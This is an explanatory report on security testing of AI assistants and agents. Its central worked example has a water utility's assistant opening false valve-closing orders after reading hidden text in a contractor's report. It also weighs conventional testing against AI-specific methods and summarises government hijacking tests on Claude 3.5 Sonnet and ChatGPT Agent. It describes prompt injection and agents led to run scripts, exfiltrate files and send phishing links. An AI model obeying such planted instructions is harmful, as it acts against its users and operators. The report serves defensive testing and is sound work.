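Testers can use several public references to fill in such a table. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with CISA, the NSA and agencies in three other countries, recommends threat modelling with OWASP's material on generative AI and with MITRE ATLAS. MITRE is a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, and ATLAS is its catalogue of the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems, based on real attacks and red-team demonstrations. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning provides common names for the techniques. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists the taxonomy as final in March 2025.

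The contractor's route exploits what the Australian guidance calls a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with fewer rights manipulates into using its greater ones. The assistant is the deputy here because it can open a maintenance order, which the contractor cannot do directly.

The testers also have reason to include an attacker who wants to disrupt the water supply. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, warned in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems at critical infrastructure organisations. The warning doesn't show that anyone has attacked a utility through an AI assistant, so the testers treat that route as plausible but unproven.

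At the end of this stage, the utility has a list of attack scenarios and the reasons for including some and leaving out others. The testers can still miss an attack that nobody thought of. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the existing catalogues focus on language models and may not fully cover attacks specific to AI agents.

### Test copies, time windows and stop rules

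If the contractor scenario works, a crew could drive out to close a valve that should stay open. The testers therefore run most of their attacks on a copy of the assistant, connected to a copy of the work-management software whose orders don't reach any crew. CISA recommends using test infrastructure, where possible, before putting AI into production in industrial settings, and a copy is just as useful for testing a system that staff already rely on.

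The copy has to match the live system closely. OWASP recommends testing with the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings. If the IT department gives the copied account only the rights it should have had, the testers won't discover that the real account has a supervisor's rights. If the store contains 50 sample documents instead of the 40,000 real ones, the search component will return the hostile report far more often than it would in the live system.

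Even a careful copy will differ from the original in some ways. It has no dispatcher who knows that a particular valve feeds the hospital, and no employee hurrying to clear a queue of orders at the end of a shift. The intrusion alarms may not cover it. A copy with all the real documents needs the same protection as the original because it holds the same secrets.

For these reasons the testers repeat a few important attacks on the live system, under tighter limits. In the example, they work on two weekday mornings when the IT department and the vendor's contact are on duty and no storm or major repair is under way. They cap the number of questions per minute so that staff don't lose the service. Any false order must name a valve number that doesn't exist, and the chief dispatcher knows to cancel it. Other staff don't know about the test, because the utility also wants to learn whether they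 notice it.

Stop rules specify when the testers must halt without waiting for a meeting. The testers stop if an order reaches a crew, if staff lose access to the assistant, if another customer's data appears, or if a test document turns up in an answer to an employee who isn't taking part in the test. They also stop if they find signs of a real intruder, since continuing could destroy evidence.

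Before the first live attack, the utility checks that the stop rule works by switching off the assistant's account and confirming that orders cease and that staff can write them by hand. After the test, the testers delete their documents and then search for them. OWASP advises checking that a deleted document has also gone from the search index and any cache, because the model could otherwise still receive it.

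### Scanning the servers and interfaces

The testers scan the utility's internet addresses from outside and the assistant's servers from inside the network. The scanner lists the services that respond, identifies their software versions where it can, and checks for published vulnerabilities that match. In the example, it finds the trial interface, which doesn't require a password, and an outdated program that converts uploaded files into text.

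For each result, the testers record the address, time, software version and response. They check important results by hand because scanners often report a weakness based on a version number, and the vendor may have fixed the fault without changing that number.

A clean scan would show little about how the assistant behaves, such as whether the model follows instructions in a document. It would also not detect the account's excess rights or anything on servers outside the agreed scope. Scanning is still worthwhile because an intruder who gets in through an old file converter does not need to manipulate the model.

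### Testing the configuration

The testers export the account's rights and match each one to a task. The assistant needs to open orders, but it has a supervisor's rights, so it can also close orders, change their priority and edit other people's orders.

The testers also check when the software verifies those permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that some systems do this only at start-up, which lets an attacker keep using an approval that should have expired. The testers withdraw a permission on the copy mid-session, then see whether the assistant can still use it.

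Testers need to check access to documents separately. They query the search component directly, using the logins of employees in different departments, and compare the results with what each employee is allowed to read. Under OWASP's standard, the search component fails if it returns a passage the employee isn't allowed to read, even if the model's answer leaves it out, because the passage has already left the protected area.

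Finally, the testers examine the logs. A useful log would show who asked the question, which documents the search returned, what action the model requested and what the software did. The utility's log records only that "assistant" opened an order, so an investigator could not trace a false order to a contractor's report. The testers also check that the assistant's account cannot alter or delete the log. The international guidance describes a fictional agent that wipes firewall logs at a malicious insider's request because its permissions allow it to.

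Much of this is ordinary security work. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* notes that many organisations already apply the agency's general controls and have procedures for assessing them, so the utility can extend its existing reviews of accounts and logs to the assistant.

The evidence consists of exported settings, a table that matches rights to tasks, and the search results for each login. The testers can see from these records which actions the system permits, but not whether an attacker could trigger one. A configuration can also be dangerous even when it is what the operator intended. The utility wanted an assistant that reads contractors' reports and opens maintenance orders, and that combination makes the false order possible.

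### Penetration testing the conventional parts

The penetration testers now try to use the weaknesses they found. They retrieve one harmless document through the trial interface, which shows that a stranger could read the store, and then stop. They check whether a malformed file can crash the outdated converter or run a program on its server. They also test whether one employee can take over another's session.

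In one test, the testers bypass the model and use the assistant's login on the copy to send requests directly to the interface through which the assistant opens orders. OWASP recommends this approach because it shows which actions the software itself will block. The vendor has instructed the model never to raise an order's priority, but the software accepts such a request from the assistant's account. The instruction is therefore the only safeguard, and it fails if someone persuades the model to ignore it.

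The testers record each request and response, with the time and the account used, and keep only as much of the utility's data as they need for proof. Their results depend on their skill and the time available, so a more patient attacker might succeed where they failed. The tests also don't measure how easily the model can be persuaded to make a harmful request.

### Testing the model's behaviour

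Before attacking the model, the testers ask it ordinary questions to check that it answers correctly and that the normal controls work. Otherwise, they could mistake an existing fault for the effect of an attack. They ask the same questions again during the retest to see whether a repair has made the assistant less useful.

The test then covers several types of attack. An employee may try to persuade the assistant to reveal records or take actions that its instructions forbid, either in one message or gradually over a long conversation. OWASP recommends testing both, because a model that refuses a single request may comply later in the conversation. An outsider may plant instructions in a document. An attacker may also try to extract passwords or personal details from the material the model receives.

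To test planted instructions, the testers upload documents containing them through the contractors' folder, so that each document goes through the same conversion and filtering as a real report. The documents cover subjects that staff ask about. The testers record separately whether the search component retrieved the document and whether the model acted on it, so that if nothing happens, they can tell whether the model resisted the attack or never received it.

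The testers check whether an attack worked by looking for a new order in the work-management software. They can't rely on the model's answer, which may read like a normal summary even when the attack has opened an order. They repeat each attack many times because the same input can produce different actions. OWASP advises reporting how often an attack succeeds rather than a single pass or fail.

For each run, the testers record the document, the question, the model version, the retrieved passages, the requested action and the outcome. They can try only a small share of the possible wordings, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that minor changes in phrasing may change evaluation results. They add that AI agents may behave differently under evaluation. A vendor update can also change the model's behaviour after the test.

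### A report that opens a false maintenance order

The most serious finding in the example comes from the contractor scenario. The testers upload a pump inspection report that looks ordinary to a human reader but contains hidden text telling the assistant to open an urgent order to close a valve. They then use an employee account on the copy to ask what the latest inspection found.

The search component retrieves the report. The model writes an accurate summary of the pump's condition and, in the same response, requests the maintenance order. The application passes on the request without checking it, and the work-management software accepts it because the assistant's account has the necessary rights. The employee sees only the summary, while the order joins the crew's queue and looks like any other order there.

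The model opens the false order in six of the 20 runs in which it receives the report. The testers then repeat the attack on the live system, using a valve number that doesn't exist. The order appears on the third attempt, and nobody questions it before the chief dispatcher cancels it as planned.

For the attack to work, someone must be able to upload the report, the search must return it, and the model must follow the hidden text. The application must then forward the request, the account must have permission to carry it out, and the order must reach the crew without review. The utility could stop the attack by removing any one of these conditions.

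The testers report the finding the same day. While the utility decides what to do, it withdraws the assistant's permission to open orders, and staff go back to writing them by hand.

### Rating likelihood and consequence

Under OWASP's method, a system fails a test if the operator cannot accept the harm given how likely the attack is. OWASP advises assuming that attackers already know the technique, so for instructions hidden in documents, the likelihood depends mainly on whether an attacker can find a route into the system and get a document through it unnoticed.

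At the utility, 40 people have contractor logins and nobody reviews their uploads. An outsider would need to steal one of those logins, so the attack is harder than one that anybody on the internet could attempt. Once the report is in the store, the attacker only has to wait for employees to ask about the pump.

The success rate of six in 20 understates the risk over time, because the attack gets a new chance each time the model receives the report. If the true chance is 30 per cent and each occasion is independent, the probability of at least one false order after *n* occasions is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or about 83 per cent after five. The testers rate the likelihood as medium because the need for a login is the main obstacle.

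The consequence depends on which valve the order names and what the crew does. The crew might at best notice the mistake and lose an hour, or at worst close a main that supplies a hospital. The crew could reopen the valve the same day, but a loss of pressure can let contaminated water into the pipes, and the utility might have to tell residents to boil their water. The testers rate both the consequence and the overall finding as high.

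They rate the open trial interface high for likelihood because anyone can reach it, and medium for consequence because it exposes documents without allowing changes. The utility closes it first because this takes no more than an hour, even though the false order is the more serious finding.

OWASP's severity criteria for AI agents include how much an agent can do without approval, whether the effect persists, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. OWASP is also developing a numerical scoring system, and released version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the security industry's usual scale from 0 to 10, adds ten factors that can make a weakness worse in an agent, and adjusts for the threat and for existing defences.

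Such a score makes it easier to sort a long list of findings, but it can look more exact than it is. The scheme includes a caution that ordinal scores only rank findings, so a score of 8 is worse than a score of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. A general formula also leaves out local details, such as which valve feeds the hospital, so the utility's engineers should review the rating.

### Writing the report

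The written report describes each finding in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, and includes the success rate, the rating and the reasons for that rating. It also lists which repairs the utility, the vendor or the model's developer can make. The testers give the vendor only the part about its product, and they store the hostile documents separately so that a leak of the report wouldn't expose them to an attacker.

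The report also has to list what the team did not test. OWASP considers gaps in coverage to be findings. Here they include the vendor's update process and the model's handling of scanned drawings. If the report didn't mention the drawings, a manager could assume the model had handled them well. According to a 2024 MITRE memo on AI red teaming, testing and repair make a system "safer" in the areas investigated, but not safe in general.

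### Choosing a repair

The utility considers four repairs for the false order.

| Repair | Effect on the attack | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | The software refuses actions outside the assistant's task | The assistant can still misuse the rights it keeps | Some work to redesign the account, and fewer automatic actions |
| Human approval | An employee must release each order before a crew sees it | The employee may approve a false order | Staff time on every order |
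| Input filtering | A program blocks or cleans documents that seem to contain instructions | New wordings may pass, and the filter may block genuine reports | Adjustment and review of false alarms |
| A different model | The assistant may follow hidden text less often | Some attacks will probably still work | New contract terms, a full retest and possible changes in answer quality |

Filtering is attractive because the vendor can add it without changing how staff work. A filter could, for instance, catch white text on a white page. The international guidance says only that input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. An attacker can reword the instruction until it passes, and a genuine report that tells a reader to close a valve may look like an attack.

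Suppose the utility instead switches to a model that obeys the hidden text in one run out of 20, rather than six. But if the new model reads the report 20 times while answering employees' questions, the chance of at least one false order is still 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The utility would also have to test the new model for faults that the old one didn't have, and repeat the testing whenever the vendor changed models again.

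Narrower permissions work differently because ordinary software enforces them outside the model. If the account lacks permission to raise an order's priority, the software blocks the request however persuasive the hidden text is. This also protects against attacks nobody has invented yet and harmful requests the model makes without an attacker. In August, after an incident with an AI agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that poorly enforced boundaries can increase the risk that agents act unsafely or unexpectedly. The utility can change the account's permissions without waiting for the vendor and test the result with a few direct requests.

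*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, by Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, gives a more general reason for relying on outside controls. It notes that many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, whereas small code changes often repair those in conventional systems. It also argues that people can build a secure system from insecure components if the right controls surround them, so the model can remain open to manipulation as long as the rest of the installation limits the damage.

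Taking away the assistant's supervisor rights would stop it from closing orders or changing their priority, but it could still open a false order, because opening orders is part of its job. The utility therefore narrows that right as well. The assistant may now only draft orders for equipment on an approved list, and an employee must release each draft under their own login.

This design makes human approval part of the permission. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the AI system, should decide which actions need approval. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. On that basis, the utility could let the assistant add a note to an order without approval, but require an employee to release any order that affects the water supply.

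Employees who see too many drafts may start approving them without checking. OWASP suggests testing whether false urgency, confusion or fatigue leads people to approve things they should reject. The approval screen also shouldn't rely on an explanation from the same model that read the hostile report, because the report's hidden text could shape that explanation. The utility's new screen shows the equipment, the requested action and the source document, taken directly from the utility's own records.

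Changing the model can be a better fix than restricting its permissions when the harm comes from the answer itself. If a planted document makes the assistant give a wrong chlorine dose, removing permissions won't help unless the utility stops the assistant from answering at all. The utility could instead use a more resistant model, keep contractors' documents out of answers about dosing, or require staff to consult the official manual. CISA and its partners advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial environments.

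### Retesting

After the utility and the vendor have made the repairs, the testers repeat the original attack under the same conditions. In the example, the model still follows the hidden text in five of 20 runs, much as before, but each attempt now produces only a draft. When the testers send direct requests to raise a priority or close an order, the software rejects them all.

The testers then vary the attack, because a repair may block one document without fixing the cause. They change the wording, use another file type and place the instruction in a supplier's letter. They also repeat the ordinary questions from the start of the test. The assistant answers these as well as before, but it can't draft orders for six new pumps because nobody has added them to the approved list. Unless someone adds the pumps quickly, staff might ask for the old permissions back.

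The repair depends partly on people, so the testers check them too. Ten employees work through a queue of drafts on the copy. One draft is a false order, and two of the employees release it. The utility then requires a call to the control room before anyone releases an order to close a valve. The testers repeat the exercise with different staff, and the control room stops the false order each time. The utility's operations manager accepts the remaining risk in writing.

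The result applies to the assistant as it was on the day of the retest. OWASP recommends testing regularly and updating the attacks as techniques develop. The utility agrees to repeat the relevant tests whenever the vendor changes the model, someone connects a new source of documents, or the assistant gets a new permission. The logs now record the source documents behind each draft, so the IT department can check between tests whether contractors' reports are producing orders nobody asked for.

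## Are testing methods built for ordinary software enough for AI?

In the water utility example, the testers checked servers and permissions much as they would on any other system. The model was harder to fix, because it still followed hidden text after the repairs. Specialists disagree about whether such differences require a new kind of testing.

Spring and Bawa argued in CISA's 2024 post that AI testing belongs within software TEVV, which engineers have used for more than four decades. They reasoned that AI systems are software, and that software has always carried safety risks, needed tests of validity and reliability, and behaved unpredictably, so these features don't set AI apart. They accepted that AI requires "some adaptation", such as new tools and benchmarks, but saw no need for a "drastically different approach". An organisation that follows their advice also avoids running two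 testing processes side by side.

In TEVV, testers observe how a system behaves, verify that it meets its specification, and validate that it does what its users need. Spring and Bawa's conclusion depends on whether testers can still do this when the system contains a language model.

Their starting point, that AI systems are software, is hard to dispute. The assistant's application, search component and account are conventional code or settings. The model is software too, but its code mostly does arithmetic on a huge set of numbers adjusted during training, and those numbers determine what it writes. A tester who reads the code therefore learns little about whether the model will obey a hidden instruction.

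### Safety risks and the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993). Spring and Bawa attributed the deaths to a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which operations finish. The case supports their premise because it shows that conventional software caused deaths decades before anyone used a language model.

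It is less clear that the Therac-25 case supports testing methods aimed at code. Leveson and Turner considered the accidents unusual because they involved coding errors. They wrote that most computer-related accidents came from errors in the requirements, such as omissions or mishandled conditions. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, an online account, adds that the machine's radiation sensors became saturated during an overdose and indicated a low dose. It concludes that correcting particular software errors is not the way to make a system safe. Testers would have had to examine the whole machine to discover that its sensors could misread an overdose.

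### Reliability and automated braking

Spring and Bawa illustrated their second premise with automated braking, in which software interprets sensor data and helps when the driver may not react in time. The system has to handle unexpected pedestrians, slick roads and drivers who follow too closely. Its designers consider the vehicle's dynamics, the probability of outside events and the safety margin, then test whether the real system matches their assumptions.

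Part of this problem has an exact standard. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at speed *v* needs about *v*²/(2*μg*) to stop, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 kilometres per hour, the stopping distance is about 14 metres when *μ* is 0.7 and 25 metres when it is 0.4. A tester can calculate when the brakes must engage and measure whether the car stops in time. No comparable formula exists for recognising a pedestrian, and many cars use machine learning for it, so the example already contains some AI.

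The example shows that engineers needed reliability tests before AI, but those tests may not suit AI systems. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists risks that are new or greater in AI than in traditional software. They include underdeveloped testing standards, difficulty in deciding what to test, and the possible lack of a "ground truth", a known correct answer to compare with the output. NIST also said that existing cybersecurity frameworks could inform the management of AI risks but did not comprehensively cover several attacks on machine learning. Testing methods may therefore need more adaptation than Spring and Bawa described.

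### Unpredictability and Rice's theorem

Spring and Bawa's third premise is that all software is "fundamentally probabilistic". They cited Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem concerns what programs do when they run, such as whether a program ever opens a false maintenance order. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property.

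No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever open a false order. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P with its outputs disconnected, then opens a false order if P finishes. By checking the second program, we could tell whether P will eventually finish, but Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can determine this for every program.

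Spring and Bawa claim only that nobody can prove such properties "in general". Engineers can still prove things about particular programs. For example, if a program has no means of writing to the work-management software, an engineer can show that it will never open an order there. The theorem applies to programs that do exactly the same thing every time, so the limit does not come from chance.

The main obstacle to checking a language model is the number of possible inputs, not Rice's theorem. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, whereas a model that accepts a limited amount of text and produces a limited answer has a finite number of possible inputs, so a tester could in principle try them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible documents of 1,000 fragments, far too many to test. Rice's theorem supports the point that software testers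 have always worked without a universal method of proof, but it doesn't establish that their methods work equally well on a pump controller and a language model.

Race conditions are better evidence for the premise, because they can make the same program fail on one run and succeed on the next. A tester looking for one has to repeat the test, as when testing a language model. Spring and Bawa also pointed out that engineers sometimes introduce randomness on purpose, as in cryptography.

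Their last example was a 2021 flaw in NGINX, a popular web server. They wrote that a change to one or a few bytes of network input could give an attacker total control of the machine. Dounin (2021) was more cautious in the developers' own notice, *nginx security advisory (CVE-2021-23017)*, explaining that an attacker could overwrite one byte of memory, which could crash a process or potentially let the attacker run code. The flaw affected only servers that used a particular setting for looking up internet names, and the attacker had to be able to forge replies from the name server.

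X41 D-Sec, the security firm whose researchers the notice credits, traced the flaw in *Advisory X41-2021-002* (2021) to a single function that wrote a full stop just past the end of its allotted memory. The NGINX flaw shows that tiny inputs can have large effects in ordinary software. It was fixed the way conventional flaws usually are. The developers released a patch and two corrected versions, and administrators removed the flaw by installing them.

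### Patching code and changing learned behaviour

A language model has no equivalent function that a developer could correct to stop it from following a contractor's hidden text. The training that lets it follow an employee's request also leads it to follow that text. The developer can train the model further and measure how often it still follows the wrong text, but cannot point to a changed line of code and explain why the attack will no longer work.

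*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never treats that text as a command. A language model only predicts what text comes next and has no equivalent safeguard, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C advised developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to reconsider using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

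Training can reduce that risk considerably. *SecPO* (2026) presents a training method that aims to make a model resist injected instructions without becoming less useful. The most successful of three adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence they face, worked in 13.3 per cent of cases, compared with 94.0 per cent against an earlier defence called Meta-SecAlign. These are the developers' own results. Even so, letting through more than one attempt in eight would be a poor result for a software patch meant to fix a vulnerability.

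*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of such defences, similarly concludes that they partly reduce risk and that the weakness is architectural. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities and security groups recommend treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security around it. They examined eleven real attacks on agents and described how established security principles could have prevented them. Their analysis is retrospective, so it identifies plausible defences but does not measure how well they would work in new systems.

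Conventional computer systems also have unfixable flaws. Sinha and colleagues pointed to Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, and to the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure but entrenched system for directing internet traffic. Defenders patch against known attacks, make others harder to carry out, and add layers of protection. This supports Spring and Bawa's view that security teams already know how to manage imperfect systems. But Sinha and colleagues regarded such cases as exceptions in conventional software. They are more common in AI, and researchers have studied one weakness, images altered to fool a classifier, for over a decade with little progress.

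The difference also affects how testers confirm a repair. If a flaw behaves the same way every time, they can repeat the original attack once to see whether the patch blocks it. With learned behaviour, they have to compare the attack's success rates before and after the repair. Detecting a fall from 30 to 15 per cent, for example, would take about 120 runs before further training and 120 after it, by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change). The utility's 20 runs would barely be enough to detect a fall from 30 per cent to zero.

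### What counts as a specification?

Testers can only verify a system against a specification, and the specification for an open-ended assistant is incomplete. Some requirements are precise. The utility can require that an employee release each order before it reaches a crew, enforce that rule in ordinary software, and test it with direct requests. It can also check the assistant's answers about chlorine doses against the current manual. An instruction to be helpful with whatever staff ask is much harder to turn into a test.

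The same sentence about closing a valve can be sound engineering advice in one report and part of an attack in another. Whether the assistant should draft an order depends on who wrote the report, whether contractors normally make such recommendations, and what the employee asked for.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes this as a problem of judgement. It applies contextual integrity, a theory of privacy under which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. In the experiments, current classifiers could not detect manipulation of the context, and current safety training sometimes made agents both less useful and less secure. The paper proposes that testers examine the parts of the problem separately, including whether the agent identifies the relevant facts about an exchange, applies the right norm and follows it. A tester could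 then tell the utility whether the assistant mistook a contractor for an employee or identified the contractor correctly but did not act on the difference.

Strict rules make an assistant easier to verify but may stop it from doing useful work. If the utility's assistant rejected every report that mentioned a valve, it would pass the injection test but be little help to the maintenance staff. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that security claims include task performance alongside attack results.

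Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, discusses this problem. At GRT 2, a public red-teaming event, judges worked through the weekend to assess every submitted report by hand. Automated tools can repeat well-defined attacks but cannot determine which flaws matter.

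In a later account of a workshop on AI testing, CSET (2025) suggested strictly limiting what a model may do instead of listing everything it may not do. The water utility did this by narrowing the assistant's permissions, but its engineers would still have to judge whether the answers were good enough for the work.

Leveson and Turner's observation about requirements errors also applies here. Developers of conventional software have long struggled to specify everything a system should do, so Spring and Bawa could fairly call this another old problem, but it is a bigger one for a system that accepts any question an employee can type.

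### Criticisms of AI red teaming

Several critics accept CISA's placement of AI red teaming within TEVV but object to how people practise it. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) cited the CISA post, adopted its classification and called red teaming "only a small part of a more complete set of tools". They argue that red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions but has narrowed in AI to finding flaws in models.

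Majumdar and colleagues proposed examining a system at seven stages (first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement) and testing the model separately. At the first stage, a red team would ask whether the utility needs an AI assistant at all. By the time a CISA team arrives after deployment, the utility has already decided that it does and signed a contract. Majumdar and colleagues did not test their framework on a system. They acknowledged that cybersecurity practices may not transfer fully to AI, because of its probabilistic behaviour and its social setting.

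Sinha and colleagues supported the transfer more strongly, arguing that AI red teaming should be a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. They drew on a systematic review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. All the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, while none of the cyber papers did. However, none of the AI papers reported the preparatory stage in which the parties agree terms, or any scanning, vulnerability analysis or conventional exploitation. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice because much red-team work is confidential, but the review suggests that each group was neglecting the other's strengths.

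Sinha and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that software and AI are fundamentally different and need separate red teams. Some of its supporters want dedicated centres for disclosing AI vulnerabilities, or separate programmes that reward people for finding them. They worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take whichever route is easiest.

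Microsoft's experience supports this reply. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on the company's work testing more than 100 products by emulating real attacks on complete systems. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the red team found a video-processing AI application using an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program. An attacker could exploit it to make the application's server send requests on the attacker's behalf. A team that tested only the model would have missed this flaw.

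CSET's workshop, held in December 2024 with people from universities, government and companies, focused more on the quality of the tests. Participants acknowledged that AI red teaming had no agreed best practices. CSET reported that most exercises examined models in isolation, that companies published little about their methods, and that developers had weak incentives to improve them. To make results more meaningful, it suggested running the same attacks on a model with and without its safeguards, and measuring how much testers had to change a prompt to get past them. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming in organisations that develop generative AI, also cites earlier research that found that a lack of clear guidelines and reporting standards undermines red teaming.

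An organisation can also use a red-team exercise mainly for reassurance. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) reviews recent exercises in the AI industry and the research literature. It describes red teaming as valuable, but concludes that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". It includes a bank of questions to help organisations plan an exercise and explain what it covered. *Reality Check* (2025) suggests pairing red teaming with field testing, which can show whether weaknesses that attackers exploit also appear in regular use.

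### What changes for an agency

Spring and Bawa make a good case for keeping AI tests within an agency's existing security service. Their argument that this requires little adaptation is less convincing, because specifications for language models are often incomplete and repairs often fix only part of a problem. An agency such as CISA could keep its current assessment teams and add specialists to them, which would also follow the advice of Sinha and colleagues. The division of work below is based on these arguments; CISA has not published such a plan.

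| Existing resource | What carries over | What the agency needs to add |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration testers | Skill in finding exposed systems, excess rights and unsafe connections | Specialists who can attack a model through conversations and documents |
| Scanning and attack tools | Automated checks and tests of conventional software | Maintained tools that repeat attacks on a model and log each run |
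| Rules of engagement | Agreed scope, legal permission and contacts | Terms for tests that involve the model's supplier or expose testers to harmful content |
| Sector knowledge | Understanding of how an outage affects a utility or hospital | Engineers or clinicians who can say which answers would be dangerous |
| Reports | Evidence, severity and recommended repairs | Success rates, model versions and the assistant's performance on normal tasks |
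| Disclosure procedures | Private notice to suppliers and coordinated publication | Procedures for weaknesses that have no complete fix |

Tools may take the most work to develop. Cyber red teams have well-maintained collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, while Sinha and colleagues found that open-source tools for testing AI are mostly research code. An agency that builds its own tools could design them to work with its existing scanners, so a tester could follow an attack from a contractor's document through the model to the work-management software.

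Test reports need enough detail for an operator to tell whether later results are comparable. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends recording the versions of the model and the surrounding test software, the permissions, the amount of computing allowed for the model's answers, and the exact boundary between trusted and untrusted parts. If the utility's vendor changes the model, the IT department can use this record to repeat the test under otherwise similar conditions.

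Disclosure is where security teams most need to change their thinking, because they are used to reporting a specific flaw and waiting for a patch. For weaknesses that have no patch, Sinha and colleagues recommended recording a general class, such as prompt injection, and treating each product's exposure to it as a separate vulnerability. The vendor can then fix the route through the contractors' folder even though the general weakness remains.

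Other suppliers need to hear about the problem too. Sinha and colleagues described a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from a model. OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. An agency that tests many organisations' systems is well placed to notice when a vulnerability recurs, and can warn the suppliers if its confidentiality terms allow it.

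## What have government testers found in AI systems in use?

Government testers have repeatedly made widely used AI models and products follow an attacker's instructions. In one case the developer fixed the faults within a day. Nearly all the published results concern the models themselves. Most come from the Commerce Department's centre, which was called CAISI when it did most of this work and is now CAISSI, and from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

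CISA appears to have published no test of a language model used by a non-federal organisation. So the water utility can find public evidence about how models behave under attack, but not about how another utility's assistant performed.

### Hijacking an agent in a simulated office

In January 2025 the centre published experiments on agent hijacking, which is prompt injection against a system that can take actions. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. The testers ran the model in AgentDojo, a free test suite from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across an email, file or web page containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent completes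 the attacker's task.

The strongest attack already in AgentDojo worked in 11 per cent of cases. Testers from the centre and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks. They measured the results on tasks they had set aside, so a high score could not come from tuning the attacks to the test. The best new attack worked in 81 per cent of cases. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker wouldn't need to know much about a particular installation.

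The 11 per cent figure measured resistance to attacks that were already public, which Anthropic's newer model handled much better than its predecessor had. A buyer who saw only that figure would have had a poor idea of the model's security, because it gave little indication of how well the model would resist someone prepared to spend time attacking it specifically.

The centre also added more harmful tasks to the suite. In these, the attacker tried to make the agent run a program from an untrusted address, send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a tailored phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The testers often succeeded at all three.

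Across five attacker tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt at each task to 80 per cent with 25. Success rates varied widely between tasks. Running a malicious script worked often and could enable further attacks. Stealing and deleting a user's largest files, then demanding a ransom, worked much less often but would do far more damage than sending an innocuous email, which was another of the five tasks.

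These were model-level tests, because the inboxes and bank accounts were simulated. The centre released its improved version of AgentDojo for others to use, but NIST did not report any fix to the model.

### ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, the centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. This is the test that most resembles a penetration test of a live product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the centre's testers got early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version.

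They found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In certain circumstances, these could have let an attacker remotely control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. The flaws looked harmless at first because other protections blocked them. OpenAI says the centre's testers initially thought this, while CyberScoop says OpenAI's engineers did. The testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack that got past several AI-based protections, and the full chain worked about half the time.

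The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. They reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

This case supports the argument by Sinha and colleagues that AI testers and conventional security testers should work together. A team that knew only conventional software might have dismissed the two flaws as unusable, and a team that tested only the model would probably have missed them. However, the public evidence is thin. The account comes from OpenAI, which had reason to present the collaboration as a success, and it omits the number of attempts behind the 50 per cent figure and the results of any retest. For an operator, the test was also model-level, because it covered the product that OpenAI offers to everyone, without any one customer's documents and permissions.

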